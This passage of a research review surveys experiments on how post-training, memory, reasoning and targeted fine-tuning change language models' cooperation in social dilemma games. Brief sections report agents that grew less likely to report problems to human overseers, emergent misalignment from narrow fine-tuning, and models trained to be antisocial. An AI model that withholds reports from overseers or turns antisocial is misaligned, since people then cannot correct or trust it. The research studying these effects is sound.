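Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a similar decline in a very different setup. They placed 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a simulated plane, where each copy could move and played the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbors. The copies cooperated 90% of the time with no memory, 26% when they remembered one encounter with each neighbor and 8% when they remembered three. These copies had randomly assigned personality scores. Without assigned personalities, cooperation mostly held up, so how much memory reduces cooperation also depends on the personality the prompt gives a model.

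### Base, fine-tuned and aligned checkpoints compared

Neither of these experiments compared stages of training. To do so in *CoopShift*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of history at each checkpoint as

H = p(40) − p(2)

where p(40) is the cooperation rate with up to 40 visible rounds and p(2) the rate with up to 2. A negative H means that cooperation was lower with the longer history. After RLHF, for example, Nemotron-Cascade cooperated in 58.58% of decisions with the short history and 38.73% with the long one, so H is −19.85 percentage points. Its base model went from 60.89% to 54.46%, so H is −6.43. The difference between the two values, −13.42 points, shows how much more cooperation the trained checkpoint lost.

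The table gives H for all seven lineages, averaged over every game except the traveler's dilemma, where players choose from a range of claims. (Nemotron's values differ slightly from the example because the payoff settings were not quite the same.)

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
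| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Mean | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

Every SFT and aligned checkpoint cooperated less with the longer history. InternLM2 is the only lineage in which training made the decline smaller.

Most of the added decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which models learn to imitate example answers. On average, SFT checkpoints lost 6.9 points more than base models, and aligned checkpoints, which had also gone through preference training, lost another 2.8. Both estimates are imprecise because there are only seven lineages. The 95% interval for the step from base to SFT runs from −13.7 to −0.2, which only just excludes zero. The interval for the step from SFT to aligned runs from −6.9 to +1.2, so preference training may have added no further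 decline.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline in cooperation reinforces itself. If a model cooperates less after its partner defects, the partner sees this in the next round and may cooperate less too. Training could add to the decline by making a model quicker to stop cooperating or slower to try again.

The trained checkpoints also cooperated less overall. The next table shows average cooperation rates with 40 visible rounds, first at the payoffs most favorable to cooperation and then at the least favorable. For the traveler's dilemma, it gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100.

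| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 60 → 57 | 43 → 34 | 42 → 31 |
| Common-pool resource | 68 → 66 | 31 → 27 | 24 → 20 |
| Donation dilemma | 54 → 54 | 16 → 13 | 12 → 9 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81 → 70 | 52 → 42 | 46 → 34 |
| Assurance | 87 → 87 | 81 → 75 | 85 → 76 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 40 → 38 | 67 → 67 | 63 → 60 |

The gap between base and trained models is widest in the donation dilemma. At its most favorable setting, each point donated gives the other two players 2.4 points in total, so all three gain a good deal if everyone donates. Base models donated 54% of the time, SFT checkpoints 16% and aligned checkpoints 12%. The trained checkpoints also earned fewer points on average in the donation and public goods games.

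In most games, the trained checkpoints reacted more strongly to the payoffs than the base models did. Across the range of returns in the public goods game, contributions fell by about 10 points at both trained stages and by about 3 points among base models. This suggests that training made the models more sensitive to what they give up by cooperating. The traveler's dilemma is the main exception to the overall pattern, since the trained checkpoints made higher claims than the base models, which is more cooperative.

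### One decision and 200 rounds

Preference training may still make a model more cooperative when it decides only once. In the one-shot public goods game, aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more than SFT checkpoints (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9). We would expect such an effect if human raters reward cooperative answers. But in repeated play with 40 visible rounds, aligned checkpoints contributed 0.8 points less than SFT checkpoints.

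The loss of that advantage depends heavily on the DeepSeekMath lineage, whose contributions in repeated play fell from about 36% after SFT to about 4% after its last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the six lineages that ended with preference training, the aligned checkpoints still contributed about 4 points more than the SFT checkpoints on average. That average also depends heavily on one lineage, Zephyr, whose aligned checkpoint contributed 35 points more.

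The volunteer's dilemma provides firmer evidence that one-shot play is a poor guide to repeated play. Aligned checkpoints volunteered 2.7 points more than SFT checkpoints in one-shot play but 7.3 points less in repeated play, and their volunteering fell relative to SFT checkpoints in all seven lineages. The common-pool game had a similar average shift, from 3.5 points more restraint to 7.1 points less, but only five lineages shifted in that direction. In the donation dilemma, aligned checkpoints cooperated less than SFT checkpoints in both settings. The difference between aligned and SFT checkpoints changed little in the assurance game and shifted slightly in favor of the aligned checkpoints in the trust game.

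An aligned checkpoint may also cooperate less because its past games went worse. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues used the same records of earlier public goods games for SFT and aligned checkpoints and asked for one decision. They either showed the model the records or hid them, and told it either that another round was 99% likely or that this round was the last.

When another round was likely, seeing the records lowered contributions by 16 points at the SFT checkpoints and 22 points at the aligned ones, so the aligned checkpoints reacted somewhat more strongly even to identical histories. In an announced last round, the SFT checkpoints reacted more strongly, with a drop of 16 points compared with 12 for the aligned ones. This reversal is uncertain because an interval based on resampling the lineages includes zero.

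A player who cared only about points would keep the money in the last round, whatever the record showed. The models' drops in that round depended on the record, so they look more like retaliation, or like continuing the pattern in the record, than like calculation.

A separate test used scripted histories to see how much the prospect of a future changes behavior. In the common-pool game, a likely next round raised restraint by 6 points at base checkpoints, 14 at SFT checkpoints and 25 at aligned checkpoints, compared with an announced last round. A player who expects others to respond in later rounds might well behave this way. But the same change of instructions lowered the aligned checkpoints' contributions in the public goods game by 4 points and lowered claims in the traveler's dilemma at every stage. Training seems to have made the models more sensitive to talk of the future without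 giving them a consistent way to use it. (Commercial models also differ widely in the last round, as Affonso found.)

### Seven stages of Nemotron-Cascade

The seven checkpoints from Nemotron-Cascade can show what later training does, which three per lineage are too few to show. The table lists the checkpoints in the order given in Nvidia's training report, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Liu and colleagues averaged the rates, shown as percentages, over the same six games as before.

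| Latest training | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| SFT | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| Instruction following | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| Programming | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| Software repair | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

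RLHF raised cooperation by about 12 points in one-shot play but lowered it by 7 points in long games with a long history. Testing only single decisions would have missed the decline.

Instruction-following training then brought cooperation in long games back to the base model's level, but the response to history recovered only partly. H rose from −19.9 to −11.7 and was still −10.4 at the end of training, compared with −6.4 for the base model. With 40 visible rounds, the final model cooperated as often as the base model, but its cooperation had dropped further from its own level with two visible rounds. The checkpoint trained on programming is a partial exception. Its H differed from the base model's by only 1.1 points, which is well within the variation between runs, and the difference changes sign if the trust game is left out.

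Cooperation sometimes recovered without the model becoming more responsive to payoffs. With the trust game excluded, the model after RLHF cooperated about 13 points less under the least favorable payoffs than under the most favorable ones. After instruction-following training, it cooperated more overall, but this gap shrank to less than 1 point. By the end of training, the gap was back to about 13 points and the cooperation rate was still high. These figures vary a good deal between runs.

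This series is evidence against the idea that each round of post-training makes a model less cooperative. However, it covers only one lineage, in which each stage built on the ones before it, so instruction-following training might have a different effect on a model that had not first been through RLHF.

### How much depends on the base models

The large gaps in cooperation between base and trained checkpoints come mainly from three base models. In the donation dilemma at its most favorable setting, the base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu donated between 91% and nearly 100% of the time. The rates for the other base models were 43% for InternLM2, 47% for Zephyr, 2% for OLMo-3 and 1% for Nemotron-Cascade. The average was 54%, but few of the models were close to it.

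The three high cooperation rates may come from a habit of picking the first option. SmolLM2's low claims in the traveler's dilemma suggested such a habit, and the base models of DeepSeekMath and Tülu made low claims too. The prompts for *The Memory Curse*, by Liu and colleagues, use the label A0 for the cooperative action in three games and for the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. *CoopShift* builds on part of that setup. If it kept the same labels, a habit of answering A0 would explain both the high cooperation and the low claims. Training that broke the habit would then lower cooperation and raise claims, as happened in all three lineages.

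Without these three lineages, the fall in donations from base to SFT shrinks from 38 points to about 4. In the public goods game, the result reverses. At the highest return, the other four lineages contributed about 13 points more after SFT than before, and about 23 points more at the aligned stage. The decline persists in the common-pool game, averaging about 16 points from base to SFT at the most favorable setting and appearing in three of the four lineages. So the remaining lineages don't support the claim that post-training generally makes models less cooperative in repeated play, though it may be true of some games.

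Leaving out the three lineages weakens the finding about history less. Among the other four, H averages −2.7 for base models, −7.3 for SFT checkpoints and −9.0 for aligned checkpoints, and the decline grew after training in three of the four. Four lineages are too few to establish the average effect of training. A base model that ignores the payoffs, as Zephyr's did in the public goods game, may also ignore the history, which would explain why it shows no memory curse. If so, training made the model start responding to the game rather than making it less forgiving.

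The decline among trained checkpoints appeared in all seven lineages at both stages, and it can be seen without a comparison to a base model. The 95% intervals exclude zero (−13.2 to −3.1 for SFT checkpoints and −16.9 to −5.0 for aligned ones). The checkpoints were all small, but *The Memory Curse* found similar declines in models of up to 120 billion parameters. It is unknown whether training strengthens the decline in large models, because nobody has run the same comparison on their checkpoints.

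Other experiments found higher cooperation rates than *CoopShift* did. In *The Memory Curse*, five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the two-player prisoner's dilemma when they could see any history. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several open models with people, who cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Gemma and Falcon models stayed above 87%. These models didn't adjust to changing partners as people did, so their high rates suggest a fixed tendency to cooperate more than a considered response.

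Wording accounts for part of such habits. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had three large instruction-tuned models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against themselves. All three cooperated every time when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the actions were called "Circle" and "Square" and the task was described neutrally, their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. The researchers also found a bias towards the word "Cooperate" in the inner layers of Llama 3 8B. This bias was already present in the base model, and instruction tuning only changed its strength. At least in this model, some of the cooperation that looks like a result of instruction tuning comes from pretraining.

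## Reasoning training and the fall in cooperation

Reasoning training may also change how a model treats other players. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models cooperated less than ordinary chatbots from the same developers, sometimes by more than 90 percentage points. Results from later experiments with newer models are much less uniform.

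### Making GPT-4o reason first

Li and Shirado began with a public goods game in which each of four players either keeps 100 points or contributes them all to a pool that doubles. Everyone ends with 200 points if all four contribute and with 100 if nobody does.

GPT-4o made this choice 100 times in each condition. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in fewer than 40% when it first had to write five or six reasoning steps, and in 33% with 15 steps. In one five-step trial, it stated the objective, examined each option, compared the outcomes and dealt with the uncertainty by maximizing its own interest. In another condition, GPT-4o was shown its first answer and asked to reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again. Its contribution rate fell to around 40%.

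Because the model was the same throughout, differences in training can't explain these drops. The method may account for part of them. Only the multi-step answers had to follow a structured data format, and format alone can shift a model's choices. The reflection condition used plain text and produced a similar drop, but a request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong. The model already contributed 96% of the time, so nearly any change of answer would be a switch away from contributing.

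### Ordinary and reasoning models compared

The second experiment compared five pairs of models in six games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who received double. Three games measured punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing, and it could pay 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it could pay the same amount to take 30 points from a player who had taken points from someone else.

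Each model played each game 100 times. The table lists the ordinary model's result first, then the reasoning model's. Gifts and lowest accepted offers are average percentages of the 100 points. The other columns show the percentage of the time that the model cooperated or punished.

| Pair | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Lowest offer accepted | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
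|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, with thinking | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

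Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair and every cooperation game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude hardly changed in the two games with a cooperate-or-defect choice, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The results for punishment were less consistent. Only second-party punishment fell in all five pairs, and the DeepSeek and Claude models became somewhat stricter with reasoning in the other two punishment games.

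The Claude and Qwen pairs are the most informative because each compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. In the other three pairs, the reasoning model is a separate release. Li and Shirado assume that paired releases share most of their training data and design, but outsiders can't check this, and a developer may also have changed the preference training between releases. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning reasoning on lowered Claude's cooperation by 4 points and Qwen's by 100.

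Li and Shirado acknowledge that the order of the options is another weakness. Option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice, so a model that habitually picked the first option would appear cooperative and willing to punish. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose option A at least 96% of the time in each of the four games with lettered options. Such a habit can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o mostly chose option B in second-party punishment and the dictator game had no lettered options.

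In the dictator game, four of the five reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42%, at least as much as human dictators typically give. These results don't fit well with news coverage such as PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*, which presented the finding as one about selfishness. In the prisoner's dilemma, Mengel's equation predicts about 26% cooperation among people at these payoffs, so o1's 16% is much closer to human behavior than GPT-4o's 95%.

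A dislike of unequal outcomes could explain why o1 gave generously in the dictator game but rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the dictator game, the partner starts with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner already has 100 points, and a player who gives theirs away ends with nothing if the partner keeps everything. Even a fair-minded player would hold back if they expected the partner to do that.

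### Free riders in groups

To see how free riding affects a group over time, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds. Each group contained GPT-4o, o1 or both, with 100 runs per mix. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points on average, close to the maximum of 4,000, while groups of only o1 gained 740. Each o1 that replaced a GPT-4o lowered the group's total. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. GPT-4o then began to contribute less and o1 slightly more, which reduced o1's advantage. The contribution rate in evenly mixed groups started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

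*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found free riding among reasoning models in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without these options. The prompts did not state a goal.

The four ordinary models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and gave 5 or fewer 69% of the time, while o1-preview contributed 9.2 and did so 51% of the time. Human players in the experiment that inspired the study contributed 18.3 on average and punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

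OpenAI made all the reasoning models in this experiment, so the results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of OpenAI's other training choices. The study also tested o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Contributions were less steady at high effort, where 30% were 5 tokens or fewer, and the figures for that setting come from a single run. Even so, if each extra step of reasoning made a model more selfish, one would expect average contributions to fall as effort increased.

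### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

Li and Shirado propose that a model answering quickly reproduces norms of sharing it learned in training, when human feedback rewarded prosocial answers. In their explanation, a model that reasons for longer compares the payoffs and finds that defecting is the dominant strategy in a one-shot dilemma, meaning that it gives the highest payoff whatever the other players do.

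The paper's title comes from a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, which found that people who decided quickly were more likely to contribute to a public good, while those who took longer were more likely to free ride. They concluded that cooperation is often intuitive and that deliberation can suppress it. Li and Shirado acknowledge that later human experiments gave mixed results, and they cite one that linked extreme time pressure to more selfish choices. The parallel between models and people therefore relies on a disputed theory. It may also be superficial, since a model's fast answer reflects its training and isn't evidence of how human intuition works.

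Li and Shirado also suggest that reasoning techniques make models competitive because the techniques originated in games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This idea has little direct support. Reasoning training now relies heavily on mathematics and programming, and the Nemotron-Cascade checkpoints cooperated almost as much after mathematical training as before it. However, the DeepSeekMath lineage stopped contributing after its mathematical stage, so the effect of mathematical training seems to depend on the model and the rest of its training.

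Models' written reasoning offers some support for the simpler account based on payoffs. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o1-mini justified contributing nothing on the grounds that this maximized its own payoff. Appeals to Nash equilibrium were 32 percentage points more common in groups whose cooperation collapsed than in groups whose cooperation grew. But written reasoning does not reliably show what caused a model's choices. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a case in which a model's choices changed with the identity of the other party, but its reasoning did not clearly attribute the change to the other party's identity.

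Defection may also result from a sensible reading of the task. Li and Shirado's prompt said that the model was taking part in a study, described how players earn points and stated that future interaction was uncertain, but it did not specify a goal. A model trained on problems with one correct answer could easily treat the question as a puzzle about earning the most points. It might then defect in the game and still advise a real group to cooperate. If so, reasoning training changes which goal a model infers when none is stated, which matters because users often leave their goals unstated too.

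This defense doesn't apply to every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) used a task in which agents lost nothing by helping others, so withholding help brought no advantage. Yet 39.3% of the private thoughts written by OpenAI's o3 contained explicit reasoning about withholding or bargaining. The share was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is also a reasoning model, and for Claude Sonnet 4. o3 seems to have reasoned as if it were in a market, though the rules gave it no reason to.

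### Tests on newer models

The sharp divide between cooperative chatbots and uncooperative reasoning models has not held up in general. In one-shot games, this is partly because newer models can defect without any written reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma. The five newer models nearly always defected, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, though less in the public goods game.

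Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned the conclusion that reasoning usually reaches and no longer need to work through the steps. But the prompts instructed every model to maximize its own points, so defection shows that a model can follow that instruction and is only weak evidence of how it behaves by default.

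The same models cooperated much more when the rules made cooperation worthwhile. Their average score rose from 0.07 in one-shot games to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. It reached 0.80 when players could agree on binding payments that depended on each player's actions. In the repeated games, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

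Affonso's repeated games also include pairs that differ mainly in reasoning. Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time in its standard mode and 39.3% in its thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). These games used neutral labels in random order, which removes the problem with option A. (Cooperation differs far more between developers than between these modes.)

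The gaps could be small partly because Affonso's standard models also wrote some visible reasoning before choosing. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did nothing to prevent the supposedly direct answers from including reasoning. When they told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. Reasoning in the baseline can hide a real effect of reasoning but can't easily create one, so it is a bigger problem for Affonso's null results than for the drops that Li and Shirado found.

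Removing the reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. In the prisoner's dilemma run by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama 3 8B defected in almost every round when it answered directly. The larger models sometimes still cooperated when they reasoned step by step.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest examples of cooperative reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners and cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time overall. They cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, and 18% of the time with a partner programmed to exploit them. Older models without built-in reasoning cooperated with the generous partner 74% of the time.

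De Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the reasoning models always did. The older models evidently misread the payoffs often, which makes their choices in the dilemma harder to interpret as kindness. The two generations also differ in size, data and preference training, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

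*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) varied reasoning more directly, testing Gemini models at four levels of reasoning effort. The models were told how similar the other player was to them. Cooperation rose with similarity at every effort level, but the models switched from defecting to cooperating gradually at low effort and abruptly at high effort. More reasoning seems to have made them apply a similarity threshold more strictly without making them less cooperative in general.

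None of these later experiments repeats Li and Shirado's one-shot games with an open goal, and the models they tested already have successors. A current model might still give away or contribute less when it reasons in such a game. In repeated games, though, a reasoning model's cooperation depends heavily on its partner and can be very high when the partner is generous.

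## Making a model selfish or altruistic on purpose

Released models differ in several ways at once, so some researchers take a single model and change how it treats other players. They either train it further or alter its internal activity while it answers. If a model made selfish in one game also became selfish in others, that would suggest that the same tendency influences its choices in all of them.

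### Training GPT-4o on a utility function

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o into a self-interested version and a moral version. Both learned from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before responding. The model isn't told which role it will have, so it gives a three-part strategy: whether it cooperates when moving first, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. The strategy 1|0|0, for example, cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second.

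The self-interested version's target was to maximize its own expected points:

u(x, ŷ) = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ)

Here x is the player's strategy, ŷ is what the player believes about the partner's strategy, and ζ is a possible sequence of moves. η is the probability of that sequence and π is the number of points the player earns from it. The moral version's target adds a second term:

u(x, ŷ) = (1 − κ) · Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ · Σ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ)

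The added term is what the player would earn if the partner used the same strategy. It expresses Kant's principle that people should act as they would want everyone to act. Both terms had equal weight (κ = 0.5). Neither formula includes the partner's points, so this kind of morality differs from altruism.

In one training example, the payoffs were T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. The examples assumed that partners behave like the human players in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection. A self-interested player who moves second always defects, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. For a player who moves first, the expected points are:

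- cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
- defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

The self-interested strategy is therefore 1|0|0. Even a selfish player opens by cooperating here, because this makes the partner more likely to cooperate, and the player loses little if the partner defects.

Under the moral formula, 1|1|0, which also repays cooperation, scores higher than 1|0|0. Averaged over the two roles, 1|0|0 earns 51.2 points against the expected partner and 1|1|0 earns 49.7. But if both players use the same strategy, 1|0|0 earns an average of 62 and 1|1|0 earns 81. Weighting the two cases equally gives 56.6 for 1|0|0 and 65.3 for 1|1|0. A κ of 0.1 would have been enough to put 1|1|0 ahead.

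Lu and colleagues generated 400 such examples for each version, with different payoffs and a written calculation in each. They then tested the models on six sets of payoffs in each of three games. In their trust and ultimatum games, the players choose between two options instead of naming an amount. The table gives the percentage of the time each player took the action, with human results from the earlier experiment for comparison.

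| Action | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invest | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: return money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
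| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

Fine-tuning on 400 examples was enough to stop GPT-4o from repaying cooperation in the game used for training. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate when the prompt described it as self-interested.

The moral version's averages in the dilemma are close to GPT-4o's, but its choices under one set of payoffs show that it had learned something new. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, two players who both use 1|0|0 average 50 points, more than the 45 they get from mutual cooperation. Under the moral formula, the best move after the partner cooperates is therefore to defect. The moral version cooperated only 32% of the time in that position, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

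The self-interested version learned its formula less well. It always cooperated when moving first, although under the beliefs used in training a selfish player should defect first in five of the six test games. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because they deliberately included many training examples in which cooperating first was the best choice. The model seems to have learned the usual answer, 1|0|0, more than the calculation behind it. The test format may also have contributed by limiting answers to 20 characters, which left no room to calculate.

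### Results outside the training game

A self-interested trustee should never return money, but the self-interested version returned it 55% of the time. It also returned money more often when it had to give up more points to do so. When returning the money would leave each player with 50 points, it returned the money 40% of the time if it had to give up 30 points and 82% of the time if it had to give up 40.

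In the ultimatum game, the models' behavior is even further from the target. In the most unequal version of the game, the responder could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10. GPT-4o accepted 54% of the time, but the self-interested model always refused. The moral model accepted only 2% of the time and always proposed equal splits, although Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian player would propose an unequal split and accept any offer.

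OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which had no such fine-tuning, behaved like self-interested players in all three games. They accepted ultimatum offers but otherwise almost never cooperated. Ordinary reasoning training thus produced behavior closer to textbook self-interest across these games than direct training on a selfish utility function did.

The researchers also had the models set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. When the prompt emphasized long-run profit, two copies of GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, two self-interested copies charged 1.73 and two moral copies charged 1.64. When the prompt mentioned the benefits of undercutting a rival, the averages were 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44, respectively. Each average comes from only three runs.

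Lu and colleagues see the moral version's low prices as consistent with its Kantian preference, but the formula implies the opposite. If both firms charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price, so a firm that gives weight to this case should charge more than a selfish one. The formula also gives no weight to customers. The training changed how the model set prices, but the intended preference did not carry over to the new task. Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as with GPT-4o, which cooperated readily in the games and charged customers the most.

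In another test, the models rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians. The self-interested version gave an average rating of 20 out of 100 when the passenger was a family member and 87.5 when it was a coworker. The moral version's averages were 66 and 67, which are consistent with an impartial rule. The self-interested version's ratings are harder to attribute to self-interest, because it also gave very low ratings to a car that would protect its passengers, which a selfish buyer would presumably prefer.

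### Rewarding moral play

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) used rewards instead of example answers to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It compared a selfish reward with rewards based on moral theories, including a utilitarian one based on the players' combined payoff. A model that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn this when the reward changed.

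Some of the moral strategies carried over to four other simple two-player games. But the utilitarian model cooperated even in a game where defection was better for the pair, and swapping the labels of the actions changed its behavior. It may have learned to pick a particular option more than to compare how the options affect both players. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the moral training had generalized.

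*Pedagogical Games* reports a more demanding test, in which a model fine-tuned on games described only in numbers, with no moral language, took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This is the best evidence so far that training in games can change behavior elsewhere, although 35% is the largest improvement, not the typical one. The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, and only when the complexity of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not produce it. Lu and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues both trained on two-player games, which may partly explain why their results carried over unevenly.

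Rewarding a model for a group's success doesn't reliably make it more cooperative in other settings. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization of up to nine agents that all received the same reward for the joint result. The agents offered one another more help as training progressed. In separate tests of collective action, however, cooperation improved unevenly and depended on incentives and enforcement. The agents nearly always refused harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios. Helping teammates and being open with outsiders seem to be separate tendencies, at least in this model.

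### Harmful training on a narrow task

Training can also unintentionally make a model behave worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to harmful behavior on a much wider range of prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but notes that researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far. If narrow harmful training makes a model generally antisocial, the model would probably defect and exploit its partners more often in games.

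The closest evidence comes from moral dilemmas. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to show antisocial personality traits. When the harmful act was wrong both by its consequences and by moral rules, these models endorsed it 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the original models. The rate was 54.0% for models trained to be Machiavellian. Results varied considerably within the antisocial group (standard deviation 22.4 points). Answers to these dilemmas can't show how the models would behave in games.

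Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training could reverse the misalignment, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. A convincing test in games would therefore compare harmful training with harmless training on examples of the same length and format.

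### Steering features inside Llama

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it answers. Unlike fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, often in ways that are hard to trace, it leaves them unchanged. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* applied steering to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the dictator game.

As the model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. A single number usually has no clear meaning, because many different signals are mixed together. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the list from a much larger set of features, with only a few active at a time:

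h ≈ Σ fᵢ · dᵢ

Here h is the list of numbers, dᵢ is the direction in which feature i changes it, and fᵢ is how active the feature is. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) explains that training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most features inactive. The resulting features often correspond to ideas a person can recognize, such as an equal split. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that the features may not cover everything the model represents.

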